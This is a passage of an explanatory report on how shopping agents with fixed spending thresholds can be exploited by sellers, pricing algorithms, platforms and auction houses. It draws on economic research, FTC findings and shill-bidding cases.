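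A buyer starts at one of the two firms at random. If both use low marketing, she compares their prices. If both use high marketing, she buys where she starts, whatever the price. If only one uses high marketing, she stops at her first firm when its price meets an intermediate aspiration, which may be higher if that firm is the one with high marketing. If she finds no satisfactory price, she buys the cheaper product.

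Papi sets costs at zero, the buyer's value at 1 and the higher intermediate aspiration at α. A firm can always use high marketing and charge α. The half of buyers who start at that firm will buy from it whatever its rival does, so it earns at least α/2. Competition therefore can't push profits to zero the way it does when every buyer compares offers.

In equilibrium, both firms randomise their prices and marketing. Scaled to the laptop example, with a cost of $600 and a value of $1,000, an α of one half corresponds to $800. Each firm earns about $114 per buyer in the market, more than the $100 it could guarantee itself. A firm charges $900 on average with high marketing and $816 with low marketing, and buyers pay about $829 on average. Papi suggests that the link between marketing and prices can help explain why American mortgage lenders who advertise more sell more expensive loans.

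In the model, more searching also doesn't always lower prices. When the rival uses high marketing, a buyer who starts at a cheap firm with low marketing may stop there or check the rival, find a higher price and come back. The same firm makes the sale either way, so neither firm has a reason to change its price. An agent may check ten shops because its threshold is low, and its logs can make it look thrifty even if the extra searching puts no pressure on prices.

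Papi assumes that marketing changes the buyer's aspiration. Marketing can't change a $900 limit in a program's settings, but it might change a limit that an agent works out while reading product pages.

### Better terms for maximisers only

Buyers who compare offers protect satisficers because a shop that cuts its price for one group has to cut it for the other. A seller who offers several versions of a product may be able to avoid cutting the price for both. Papi (2013), in *Satisficing and maximizing consumers in a monopolistic screening model*, considers a monopolist who sells to two kinds of customer and can't tell them apart. The maximiser trades price against quality, while the satisficer rejects any product above a maximum price or below a minimum quality.

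Suppose the satisficer wants a laptop with at least 16 gigabytes of memory for $900 or less, and the most profitable laptop for the maximiser has 24 gigabytes and costs $850. If the monopolist offers that laptop, the satisficer buys it too, because it more than meets both requirements. So the monopolist may instead offer the maximiser a laptop with even more memory at just over $900. The maximiser finds this just as attractive, but the satisficer rejects it because of its price. The monopolist can then sell the satisficer a laptop with exactly 16 gigabytes for exactly $900.

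This pays unless enough customers are maximisers, because the monopolist earns less from each maximiser than he would with the $850 laptop. Papi shows that the satisficer gets something better than her aspiration only if the share of maximisers is above a certain level and the product that suits them best beats her aspiration on both price and quality. Otherwise she gets exactly what she said was good enough. Papi assumes that the monopolist knows her aspiration and leaves open what happens if he doesn't.

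An agent that checks each requirement separately can reject an excellent offer because it is a dollar over the price limit. An agent that weighed price against memory would be harder to distinguish from the maximisers.

### When software sets the prices

The calculations for the mixed market assume that sellers find the equilibrium and draw their prices from it. Greenwald and Kephart thought this unrealistic, so they simulated sellers that use simpler pricing programs, which they called pricebots. Their market had five sellers and 1,000 buyers, and 75% of the buyers compared all the prices. The rest picked a seller at random and bought if the price was no higher than what the product was worth to them.

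They tested three pricing programs, each time with all five sellers using the same one. The first drew prices at random from the equilibrium distribution. The second treated the other sellers' current prices as fixed and chose the most profitable price in response. The third used no information about buyers or rivals. It changed its price in small steps, continuing in the same direction until profits fell, then reversing.

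| Pricing program | Share of the highest possible profit | Average price for the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the equilibrium | 26% | $677 |
| Best reply to rivals' current prices | 52% | $755 |
| Small steps in whichever direction pays | 84% | $852 |

The last column converts their results to a cost of $600 and a highest acceptable price of $900. The second program produced price wars. Sellers undercut each other by tiny amounts until the price was close to the equilibrium minimum. Then one seller raised its price back to the top, the others followed, and the cycle started again.

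In the simulation, the simplest pricing program was the most profitable. Its price wars usually involved only two sellers at a time and ended easily when the timing or size of a price step changed. Prices drifted up towards the monopoly level, although the programs exchanged no messages and three quarters of the buyers took the lowest price on offer. Comparing prices helps a buyer little when every price is high, but a firm threshold of $800 would at least have kept her from paying $852. The simulation is from 1999 and its programs are crude, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

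*Satisficing Search and Price Competition* (Kamble, Banerjee and Hssaine, 2020) studies pricing algorithms that face satisficing customers. Two firms offer interchangeable services, such as rides. Customers differ in how much they are willing to pay, and each tries the firms in her own preferred order and takes the first one priced below her limit. The algorithms use local information to adjust prices gradually in the direction expected to raise revenue.

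In numerical experiments, the algorithms often settled at prices where the firm with fewer customers couldn't gain from a small price change but could have earned far more at a very different price. A deep price cut can be profitable when a small one isn't, because a firm that is much cheaper than its rival also attracts customers who found the rival too expensive. An algorithm that tests only small changes may never discover these deeper cuts. The smaller firm's losses, compared with charging its best possible price, grew in proportion to time. Kamble and colleagues propose a remedy and test it in their model.

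## How fast can a seller learn a threshold it was not told?

A seller can find out what an agent will accept by trying different prices. For example, a company's purchasing agent buys many laptops from him, one at a time, and always accepts $900 or less. The seller knows only that the agent's threshold is between $600 and $1,000.

The seller starts at $800, the middle of the range from $600 to $1,000. The agent accepts, so its threshold is at least $800. The seller then keeps halving the remaining range. The agent accepts $900 and refuses $950, $925, $912.50 and $906.25. After six offers, the seller knows the threshold is at least $900 and below $906.25. Halving a $400 range six times leaves $6.25, so six offers locate any fixed threshold in this range to within $10.

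This method needs repeated purchases, because each acceptance ends a sale. For a single laptop, the seller can instead start at $1,000 and lower the price by $10 at a time. If the agent answers every offer and has nowhere else to shop, it buys when the price reaches its $900 threshold, and the seller loses nothing by starting high. The repeated purchases can also come from different users. If a thousand people use the same agent with the same default threshold, the seller learns it from the first few and charges the rest accordingly. He may not need test offers if he can infer the threshold from personal data, but they work even when he knows nothing about the user.

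### Why a careful seller takes smaller steps

Halving takes only six offers but costs the seller $1,300 in lost profit. For example, he makes $100 less when the agent accepts $800 than he would have made at $900, and he loses the whole $300 profit when it refuses $906.25, although that price was only $6.25 too high.

Since overshooting is so expensive, the seller does better to approach the threshold from below. He can work in rounds, each starting from the highest price the agent has accepted. In each round, he raises the price by a fixed step until the agent refuses or he reaches the top of the remaining range, then switches to a much smaller step. With steps of $200, $100, $25 and $1.56, he offers $800, $900, $925 and $901.56. The agent refuses only the last two, so the search costs him $700, and he charges $900 from then on.

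As fractions of the $400 range, those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, each the square of the one before. Smaller steps can mean more offers in a round, but each accepted offer is then closer to the threshold, and the shortfalls in one round never add up to more than $400. The refusal that ends the round costs at most another $400, so each round costs at most $800, while the remaining uncertainty shrinks extremely fast.

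### The cost of learning over 1,000 purchases

Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton worked out how small such losses can be in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). The citation for the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits them with starting the study of sellers who learn from posted prices. In their model, a seller has unlimited copies of an item, such as a song, and faces a series of buyers who each want at most one. They measure the seller's regret, which is how much less he can expect to earn than someone who knows how much buyers will pay and sets the best single price in advance.

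*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) reports that if all n buyers have the same threshold, the lowest achievable regret grows very slowly, in proportion to log log n. In base 2, log log n is about 3.3 for a thousand buyers and 4.3 for a million. In the laptop example, a seller with a thousand times as many buyers would need roughly one more round of narrowing.

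A seller who knew the $900 threshold from the start would make $300,000 on 1,000 laptops. A seller who has to find it by searching in rounds makes $700 less, a loss of under 0.25%. For any other threshold between $600 and $1,000, the same four rounds followed by a fixed price would lose him at most about $3,100.

Learning is much slower if each buyer's threshold is a new random draw, because one buyer's refusal then reveals little about the next buyer. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) reports Kleinberg and Leighton's finding that, in this case, no pricing method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √n. Their own method comes close, with regret of at most a constant times √(n log n).

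Suppose the thresholds are evenly spread between $600 and $1,000. The best single price is $800, which half the agents accept, for an average profit of $100 per buyer. At $780, 55% accept and the average profit is $99. Choosing $780 instead of $800 costs the seller only $1 per buyer, but he needs many buyers to learn which price is better. After 100 offers at one price, chance alone typically moves the observed acceptance rate by about five percentage points, as much as the difference he is trying to detect.

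These results describe how fast regret grows but don't give a dollar amount. As a rough illustration, if the constant is 1 and the unit is the $400 range, regret is $400 times the square root of 1,000, or about $12,600. The seller would make $100,000 by charging $800 throughout, so he would lose about 13% of that profit to learning. Even a seller who knows the demand perfectly would charge $800 in this market, so an agent that would have accepted $900 pays only $800. This is one reason to consider noise as a defence.

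### Buyers who refuse on purpose

None of these buyers changes its answers to mislead the seller. A buyer who expects to come back may have good reason to.

Suppose a user needs ten laptops over the coming months, each worth $1,000 to her. The seller asks $800 for the first one. If she accepts, he will ask $900 for each of the other nine, and if she refuses, he will ask $700. She gains $1,100 in total if she accepts ($200 on the first laptop and $100 on each of the others), but $2,700 if she goes without the first laptop and gains $300 on each of the other nine.

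A buyer who shows that she can pay more faces higher prices later, so she has a reason to hide it. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a name that refers to planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one the next year. A seller who can credibly promise not to raise the price after a sale gives buyers less reason to hide what they can pay, and may earn more as a result.

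*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising, where an advertiser may buy thousands of ad views a day through the same exchange, sometimes as the only bidder. In the paper, a truthful buyer accepts every price up to her value and refuses anything higher. A seller with a good learning method ends up charging her almost her full value. If she instead accepts only very low prices, the same method leads the seller to charge them.

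Ordinary regret doesn't count this loss, because low prices are the best the seller can do with a buyer who refuses higher ones. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what he would have earned by charging the best fixed price to a truthful buyer. In their model, the seller first announces his pricing method, and the buyer then chooses the answers that gain her the most over the whole series of purchases.

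A fully patient buyer cares as much about the last purchase as about the first. The seller's strategic regret against her grows in proportion to the number of purchases. Whatever method he uses, there is some value the item could have to her for which he loses at least a twelfth of the price range per purchase. With a $400 range, this is about $33 a laptop, or $33,000 over 1,000 purchases.

If a seller draws prices at random and ignores the buyer's answers, she has no reason to lie, and he soon has a good estimate of what she would pay. But he can't profit from that estimate, because she changes her answers once they affect his prices.

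A simple satisficer has no such protection. It behaves like the truthful buyer, except that it compares the price with its threshold, where she compares it with her value. It accepts $800 today because $800 is good enough, without considering how accepting will affect tomorrow's price.

### How much patience is worth

A seller can do better if the buyer is impatient. Amin and colleagues propose that the seller start at the highest possible price, cut the margin by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and never raise the price. For 1,000 purchases, they recommend a cut of about 3%. The table shows this method applied to a user who values each laptop at $1,000.

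| How her agent decides | Refusals before it starts buying | Price it then pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything up to her value | 0 | $1,000 |
| Accepts anything up to a $900 threshold | 10 | $893 |
| Plans ahead, but counts each purchase 10% less than the one before | 8 | $912 |
| Plans ahead and is fully patient | 108 | $614 |

The satisficer starts buying as soon as the price falls below $900, while the fully patient agent keeps refusing. The satisficer buys 990 laptops and gains its user about $106,000. The patient agent forgoes 108 laptops to get the other 892 at $614, and gains its user about $344,000.

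If the buyer turns out to be a satisficer with a $900 threshold, this cautious method costs the seller about $9,900, compared with $700 for the search in rounds. He therefore has to decide which kind of buyer he is probably facing.

Amin and colleagues show that when the buyer's value is fixed, strategic regret under the falling price is at most proportional to her horizon times the square root of the number of purchases. Her horizon is the sum of the weights she puts on all the purchases, which is about 10 for the impatient agent in the table. If the horizon stays short as the number of purchases grows, the seller's average loss per sale shrinks towards zero. Amin and colleagues expect advertisers to be impatient because, for example, an ad for a film is worth little long after its release.

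They propose another method for a buyer whose value changes from one purchase to the next. The seller tries each price on a list for a while, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the period, and makes each period twice as long as the last. A buyer who lies during the trial gives up good deals now to get lower prices later. The longer the trial, the more deals the buyer gives up, until lying is no longer worthwhile for an impatient buyer. Alexey Drutsa later studied pricing that doesn't depend on the number of future sales, for both truthful and strategic buyers, in work cited by *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018).

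Most shoppers, unlike advertisers, buy too rarely to benefit from refusing a good price. Someone who buys a laptop every four years gains nothing by holding out so that the next customer gets a better price. A company that supplies shopping agents to thousands of people could instruct all of them to hold out, but in the table's example the first 108 users would go without a laptop. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers in search auctions, who came back often enough to benefit from their own refusals, behaved strategically and reduced the seller's revenue.

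### Sellers trained to draw out a budget

So far the seller has learned only from acceptances and refusals. A buyer that bargains in words also makes counteroffers, which can reveal more. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to sell to such buyers. This method rewards a model for good outcomes so that it produces them more often.

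The seller was a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3. It had one product to sell and negotiated separately with three buyers, whose hidden budgets were 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. It could send seven messages, with at most three to any one buyer, so it had to choose how to divide them among the buyers. Its reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price. It got nothing if it made no sale, and a penalty if it broke a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost.

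The buyers were copies of a Qwen3 model that earlier research had trained to bargain. Liu and colleagues restricted every opening bid to 25–30% of the list price so that it would reveal little about the buyer's budget. They compared the trained seller with twelve other models, including its own untrained version, on 128 products it had not seen in training.

| Seller | Negotiations ending in a sale | Share of the cost-to-list gap kept, on sales | Sales made to the buyer with the highest budget |
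|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 after training | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 before training | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 53.9% | 19.2% | 35.5% |

No untrained seller kept a larger share than DeepSeek-V3.1. Talking to more buyers wasn't enough to find the best one, since GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all three on average and still usually sold to someone else. Liu and colleagues call the untrained sellers "satisficers" because they often settled for an acceptable offer from the buyer with the middle budget.

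One test product was a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained model talked to only one buyer and sold the caddy for $19.00. The trained model asked all three buyers for $34.99, with blunt messages such as "I cannot go below $34.99." One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The seller found this buyer, whose budget was $38.37, by holding its price and watching whose bids rose.

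The model learned this skill late in training. During the first 12 of 72 training steps, it mainly learned not to sell below cost. From then until about step 30, it closed more deals, but at prices close to cost. After that, it began to pick out the buyer with the highest budget and hold out for a higher price.

Liu and colleagues also tested their trained seller with five buyers, more varied budgets and unrestricted opening bids. When it made a sale, it kept 77.0% of the gap, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5.1. But it sold in only 70.7% of negotiations, while GPT-5.1 sold in 95.1%. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the averages were 54% and 40%. The buyer with the highest budget made the highest opening bid 63.7% of the time, so the bids partly revealed the buyers' budgets, which helped the untrained sellers.

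In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the seller three similar products and three buyers, each with a different hidden value for each product. A buyer could take only one product, so a quick, low-priced sale used up both a product and a customer. The trained seller kept 42.5% of the gap between cost and list price across all three products. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning came second with 39.2%, GPT-5.4 kept 31.5%, and the seller's untrained version kept 18.4%.

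These percentages count unsold products as zero, so they aren't comparable with the 70.0% in the single-product experiment. The trained seller beat the best untrained model by only a small margin here, but it stayed ahead in six further tests with different numbers of buyers and products, an unfamiliar product category, and values that were correlated across buyers or products. It again sold less often than its rivals, selling 64.7% of products compared with 78.1% for GPT-5.4.

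Neither experiment measures how close the seller came to a buyer's limit. Both score a sale at list price as a perfect result, even if the buyer would have paid 15% more, so the seller had no incentive to look for a threshold above the list price. The buyers were also simulations that didn't remember earlier negotiations or change tactics as the seller improved during training, so the results don't show how the seller would do against people, or against agents that refuse good offers on purpose.

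However, a shopping agent that thousands of people use may stay the same for months. A seller with a copy of it can practise as often as he likes without losing a sale. When a real customer's agent arrives, he only has to find that customer's threshold. The trained seller in these experiments had at most three messages per buyer to find it.

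## What can platforms take from automated buyers whose limits they hold or infer?

A large platform may not need to bargain to find a buyer's limit. It can estimate the limit from data about the user, or the user may have typed it into a form because the platform offered to do the buying for her. A typed limit is exact, but an estimate can be wrong, and a seller who relies on one that is too high loses the sale.

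### A price for each person

Suppose 100 users each want a laptop that costs the seller $600. The laptop is worth $1,000 to 60 of them and $800 to the other 40, and their agents accept any price up to those values. A seller who can't tell the users apart charges $1,000 and sells 60 laptops. If a platform tells the seller what the laptop is worth to each user, the seller charges each user that amount and sells all 100. The users gain nothing in either case.

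Vaguer information can help the users. Suppose the platform only sorts them into two groups. Group A has all 40 lower-value users and 40 higher-value users, and group B has the other 20 higher-value users. In group A, the seller makes $16,000 whether he charges $800 or $1,000. If he charges $800, the 40 higher-value users in the group pay $200 less than the laptop is worth to them.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Users keep | Seller keeps |
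|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $1,000 for everyone | $0 | $24,000 |
| Each user's value | $1,000 or $800, to match | $0 | $32,000 |
| Each user's group | $800 in A, $1,000 in B | $8,000 | $24,000 |

Moving one higher-value user from A to B would make $800 the better price in group A, so the result doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that extra information can produce any split of the gains in which buyers as a whole don't lose, the seller makes at least as much as he would by charging everyone the same price, and the total is no more than efficient trade would create. Users in the example can therefore gain anything from nothing to $8,000.

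A platform's choice among the outcomes the theorem allows depends on how it earns money. A platform that takes a percentage of sales earns most when every user buys at the highest price she will accept, so it would rather give the seller exact values. A platform trying to attract shoppers might prefer the two groups.

If the agents have firm thresholds below their users' values, the users keep the difference even when the platform's estimates are perfect.

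### Evidence on surveillance pricing

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, studied companies that help shops use personal data to set prices, known as surveillance pricing. Their first findings, in *FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), are based on documents from six firms, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey. The six firms together had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothes shops and online casinos.

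The tools can collect a shopper's location, the price range of her past purchases, how far she scrolls down a page and whether she leaves something in her cart. Some business-to-business tools can produce a price within milliseconds during a negotiation.

Many of the tools affect which discounts and products a person sees without changing the listed price. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway. In another, an app shows a new parent the more expensive baby thermometers first. An agent that reorders the same item whenever the price is acceptable would look like one of the pharmacy's regulars, so it might never get a coupon.

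The findings are better evidence of what the tools can do than of their effect on what shoppers pay. Several firms claimed their products raised clients' revenue by 2–5% or margins by 1–4%, but these figures come from the firms selling the tools, and margins can also rise because costs fall. Some of the firms denied that their tools set individual prices. The staff said they were still studying the broader effects on prices, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

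According to the FTC, its commissioners voted 3–2 to let the staff publish. Ferguson (2025) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the majority had rushed out summaries of a couple of months' worth of documents just before a change of president.

### How shops treat agents they recognise

An agent doesn't hesitate over a button or scroll back to a photo, so it may reveal less about its user than she would herself. Stephanie Cohen, chief strategy officer of the internet company Cloudflare, told the trade publication Digiday in late 2026 that brands would accept agents in exchange for the data they would get if the shopper came herself.

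Cloudflare also offers Web Bot Auth, a secure way for agents to identify themselves to websites. This helps shops keep out fraudsters. If most copies of an agent behave alike, a shop could also use the agent's identity to predict how it buys. The shop could then charge satisficers the highest price they will accept and compete only for buyers that compare offers.

Neither Digiday nor NDTV Profit, which also surveyed retailers' policies in late 2026, reports a shop that charges agents a different price. The disputes they describe are about access:

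| Policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| Admit selected agents | Walmart, Sephora |
| Let agents browse but not buy | Gap, Coach |
| Restrict or block certain agents | Amazon, eBay, Kohl's, United Airlines |

Amazon stopped the Grok bot from placing orders, then blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September 2026. It is also suing the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of hiding that software was doing the shopping. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that the company could work with outside agents if they agree on commercial terms.

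Shops don't yet have much to gain from special prices for agents. NDTV Profit cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents make 0.4% of the world's purchases by number and 0.2% by value.

Blocking agents can still affect the price. An agent that can't enter a shop can't compare its prices with other shops', and buyers who compare prices push them down. A user who wants software to do her shopping there may have to use the shop's own assistant. If she tells it to find "a laptop for $900 or less", the shop knows her limit.

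### What the agent sees first

A platform that knows the agent's limit can profit from it by reordering offers, without changing any prices. Suppose three shops sell the same laptop for $880, $760 and $820, the agent buys the first one under $900, and the platform earns a 10% commission. The platform earns $76 if it lists the $760 offer first and $88 if it lists the $880 offer first, but the second order makes the user pay $120 more. The platform's extra $12 is only a tenth of the user's loss, but it earns nothing extra by listing the cheapest offer first.

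*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market in which a platform can sell places in its ranking. The market had six sellers of differing quality and one shopping agent, which favoured products that were near the top of the list or had badges or persuasive descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers learned by trial and error which tactics earned them the most. Affonso measured consumers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compared this with the gain in a market where the platform ranked by quality and no seller used persuasion.

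| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' gains |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +10% |
| Platform only | −27% |
| Both | −37% |

Sellers' persuasion did no harm while the platform ranked by quality. Better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive descriptions tended to be for good products. Once the platform ranked by payment, a low-quality seller could buy a place at the top, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

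In further tests, Affonso fixed how much weight the ranking gave to payments. Persuasion by sellers still helped consumers when payments had two thirds of the weight, but became very harmful when the ranking ignored quality. This suggests that modest paid placement may do little damage.

The simulated agent was a formula that Affonso calibrated to tests of real language models. Its preference for the top of the list accounted for a 29% loss on its own, so the result depends heavily on whether real agents have a preference that strong.

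### Giving an auction site your maximum

Buyers in online auctions have given their limits to software for decades. With proxy bidding on eBay, a buyer can enter the most she is willing to pay, and the site bids for her. It raises her bid only as far as needed to beat the next-highest bidder, and never above her maximum.

Suppose the user enters a limit of $900 for the laptop, which is still worth $1,000 to her, and the only other bidder stops at $700. If bids rise in steps of $10, she wins at $710 and is $290 better off. Her limit doesn't harm her, because a real competitor sets the price.

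Suppose the seller has a friend bid against the buyer, a practice called shill bidding. The friend doesn't want the laptop and only has to make the site raise the buyer's bid.

| Friend's highest bid | Price she would pay | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | $710 | Her maximum is at least $710 |
| $750 | $760 | It is at least $760 |
| $850 | $860 | It is at least $860 |
| $895 | $900 | It is exactly $900 |

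The last line reveals her maximum. A full step above $895 would have been $905, so a price of $900 means the site has reached her limit. The friend stops there. The seller makes $300 instead of $110, and the user is $100 better off instead of $290.

Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, call this strategy "Discover-and-Stop". They argue that eBay's proxy system and the predictability of other people's bids make it unnecessarily effective. The friend is searching for a threshold, much like a seller who makes repeated offers, but he can make all his attempts on a single laptop because a bid doesn't end the auction. His main risk is bidding too high, since a bid of $910 would win the auction and leave the seller with an unsold laptop.

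Shill bidding is most profitable when there are few real bidders, because the gap between the two highest maximum bids is then usually larger. *Shill Bidding and Information in eBay Auctions* (Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu, 2022) cites an average of 2.7 buyers per eBay auction.

### How common are fake bids?

Shill bidding is older than the internet. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) traces the phrase "bidding off the chandelier" to auctioneers who pretended to see bids in ornately lit salerooms. eBay forbids shill bidding. Outsiders find it hard to measure because sellers can use several accounts or pay strangers to bid.

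Engelberg and Williams estimated that sellers or their accomplices using Discover-and-Stop placed 1.39% of all bids on eBay. In *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for a wider range of suspicious behaviour in auctions of used Toyotas on eBay Motors in 2008 and 2009. They looked for bidders who kept to one seller's auctions, bid early and often, raised the price by the smallest possible amount and hardly ever won. About 9% of bidders fitted the pattern, and 22% of listings had at least one such bidder.

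These estimates don't conflict, because one counts bids and the other counts bidders and listings. Chen and colleagues also cite estimates of 23% for rare coins and 20% for a sample of cars, laptops and perfumes. All of these figures are inferred rather than based on confessions, and an honest but timid bidder could look like a shill. Chen and colleagues had to guess which bids came from the same person, because eBay hid most of each user name.

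Shill bidding raised the sale price by an estimated 5.5% of a car's Blue Book value, a standard guide price, or $550 for a car with a guide price of $10,000. Sellers who used shills also started the bidding lower, at 13% of the guide price on average, compared with 47% in other auctions. A low starting price that looks like a bargain can therefore be part of a shill-bidding scheme.

Two experiments found very different effects of shill bidding on prices. Engelberg and Williams auctioned 30 pairs of baseball tickets and used Discover-and-Stop on one of each pair. Chen and colleagues report that this raised the average price from $73.79 to $76.65, or about 4%. They also describe an experiment with computer memory cards in which prices were 16–44% higher with shill bidding.

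Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu studied shill bidding in a laboratory, where they could see which sellers bid on their own items. In each round, a seller auctioned two identical items, one after the other, to the same four buyers. In some sessions, the seller could bid on the second item. Allowing this raised sellers' earnings, mostly at the expense of the buyers who valued the item most. Part of the gain came from the mere possibility of shill bidding, which led buyers to bid more for the first item, apparently to avoid the second auction.

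Some sellers also received the full record of bids from the first auction. It made little difference to prices or to how anyone bid, although it should have helped sellers judge how far to push each buyer. A seller who has information about limits therefore doesn't necessarily profit from it, but these sellers were people with one minute to bid, and software might make better use of such a record.

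A buyer can protect herself by bidding in the last few seconds, when a shill has no time to search for her maximum. One theory predicts that buyers who suspect shill bidding will bid late, forcing shills to do the same. Contrary to that prediction about shills, Chen and colleagues found that late bidders were less likely to fit the pattern they treated as suspicious.

### When the auction house can see the limits

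In the eBay example, the site already has the buyer's maximum, but the seller has to discover it. At some auction houses, the people who placed fake bids could allegedly look it up.

Mastro Auctions, near Chicago, sold baseball cards and other collectibles. Its customers could leave a "ceiling bid", an instruction to the house to keep bidding for them up to their limit, as the Justice Department explained in the indictment. The winner paid the house a premium of about 15–22% on top of the winning bid.

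According to the Justice Department's *William Mastro and Two Other Executives of Former Mastro Auctions Indicted* (2012), employees who were allowed to bid could see the amounts of customers' ceiling bids. Prosecutors alleged that the executives placed fake bids through company accounts and those of employees and friends. If a fake bid won, they cancelled the sale and offered the item to the next-highest bidder. An auction house that does this risks little by bidding past a customer's ceiling, because it can still sell to that customer.

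Mastro pleaded guilty to mail fraud. In his plea agreement, he admitted to a shill-bidding scheme that ran from 2002 to 2009 (Justice Department, *Former Owner Of Mastro Auctions Sentenced To 20 Months In Federal Prison*, 2015).

In a more recent case, described in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* (2026), employees of an online used-car auction site gave a car wholesaler access to other users' confidential bidding information. The department doesn't specify whether this included maximum bids. The two companies bought cars at rigged prices, relisted them, used software to place fake bids in the names of real dealerships, and shared the profits. EBlock, which had bought the auction site in 2020, agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine.

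### Advertisers who name a target

Online advertisers routinely tell platforms their limits. A shop, for example, states how much it will pay per sale on average, or the return it wants on its spending. A program called an auto-bidder then bids for individual ads on the shop's behalf. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) lists such products from Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

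Li and Tang (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that the platform supplies the auto-bidder, predicts how many sales each ad will bring and writes the auction rules, while the advertiser supplies only the goal and the limit.

The auto-bidder maximises sales while keeping the average cost at or below the target. Its objective doesn't reward saving money, so any average cost up to the target is good enough.

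For example, a laptop shop sets a target of $50 in ad spending per sale. The platform has 100 blocks of morning ads, each of which brings the shop one sale. The only rival, a printer shop, bids $20 per block. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, so the laptop shop gets 100 sales for $2,000, although it was willing to pay $5,000.

The platform can take the remaining $3,000 by setting a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. With a reserve of $50 per block, the shop pays $5,000 and its auto-bidder still meets the target. With a reserve of $51, the average cost would be above the target, so the auto-bidder would buy nothing.

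Often the platform doesn't need a reserve price. Suppose it also has 100 blocks of evening ads. Each would bring the laptop shop one sale too, but the printer shop will pay $80 for each. Because the morning ads were cheap, the laptop shop's auto-bidder can pay $80 for every evening block and still average $50 per sale. It spends the whole $3,000 it saved on ads that cost more than the shop wanted to pay.

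If a sale is really worth $60 to the laptop shop, it would have gained $4,000 by buying only the morning ads, compared with the $2,000 it gains from all 200 blocks. In Li and Tang's equilibrium, every auto-bidder whose bids are still below the highest level the system allows spends exactly up to its target.

Reserve prices now affect who gets the ads as well as what they cost. The table assumes the platform can set a separate reserve for each advertiser, equal to what that advertiser said it would pay.

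| Auction rule | Laptop shop | Printer shop | Platform receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the runner-up's bid | 200 blocks for $10,000 | Nothing | $10,000 |
| The same, with a reserve at each limit | 100 blocks for $5,000 | 100 blocks for $8,000 | $13,000 |
| Winner pays its own bid | 100 blocks for $5,000 | 100 blocks for $8,000 | $13,000 |

With the reserves, the laptop shop saves nothing on the morning ads, so it can't afford to overpay in the evening. The evening ads go to the printer shop, which values them more. The platform receives everything the two shops said they were willing to pay. If winners pay their own bids, the platform gets the same amount without reserves, because each auto-bidder bids exactly its limit.

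*Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) provides theoretical and empirical evidence that well-chosen reserve prices can raise both the platform's revenue and the total value advertisers get from ads, before subtracting what they pay. The results require that reserves don't exceed what the ads are worth to the bidders, which the platform can only estimate. If it knows how large its errors may be, it can set reserves low enough to allow for them. For instance, if an estimate of $50 could be up to 25% too high, a reserve of $40 is safe.

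Li and Tang show that an advertiser can gain by misstating its limit, even though the auto-bidder does as well as it can with whatever it is told. One advertiser's bids set the prices that others pay, so when it changes its target, the other auto-bidders adjust and the market can reach a different equilibrium. They construct cases in which an advertiser that demands a higher return ends up with more revenue. But they also show that the equilibrium is very hard to compute, so an advertiser would struggle to work out which false target to give.

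There is less field evidence than theory. Li and Tang cite data from Google's ad exchange, AdX, indicating that advertisers buy with a required return in mind. *Incentive Mechanism Design* reports from the same line of research that such bidders tend to bid less than an ad is worth to them. These findings support the theory's description of buyers but don't show how much platforms have earned from knowing buyers' target returns.

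### Who gains when the price rises

A buyer is at risk when someone who knows her spending limit earns more if she pays more. The table shows what each party that knows the user's $900 limit would gain if the price of her laptop rose from $710 to $900.

| Who holds the limit | How they earn money | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The sale price | $190 |
| Auction house | A premium of 20% | $38 |
| Marketplace | A commission of 10% | $19 |
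| Broker | A flat fee | $0 |
| Broker | A fifth of any saving below $900 | −$38 |

The last broker can safely know the buyer's limit, and needs it to calculate the fee. The buyer would have to make sure the limit was honest, since a higher one would increase the fee on the same purchase.

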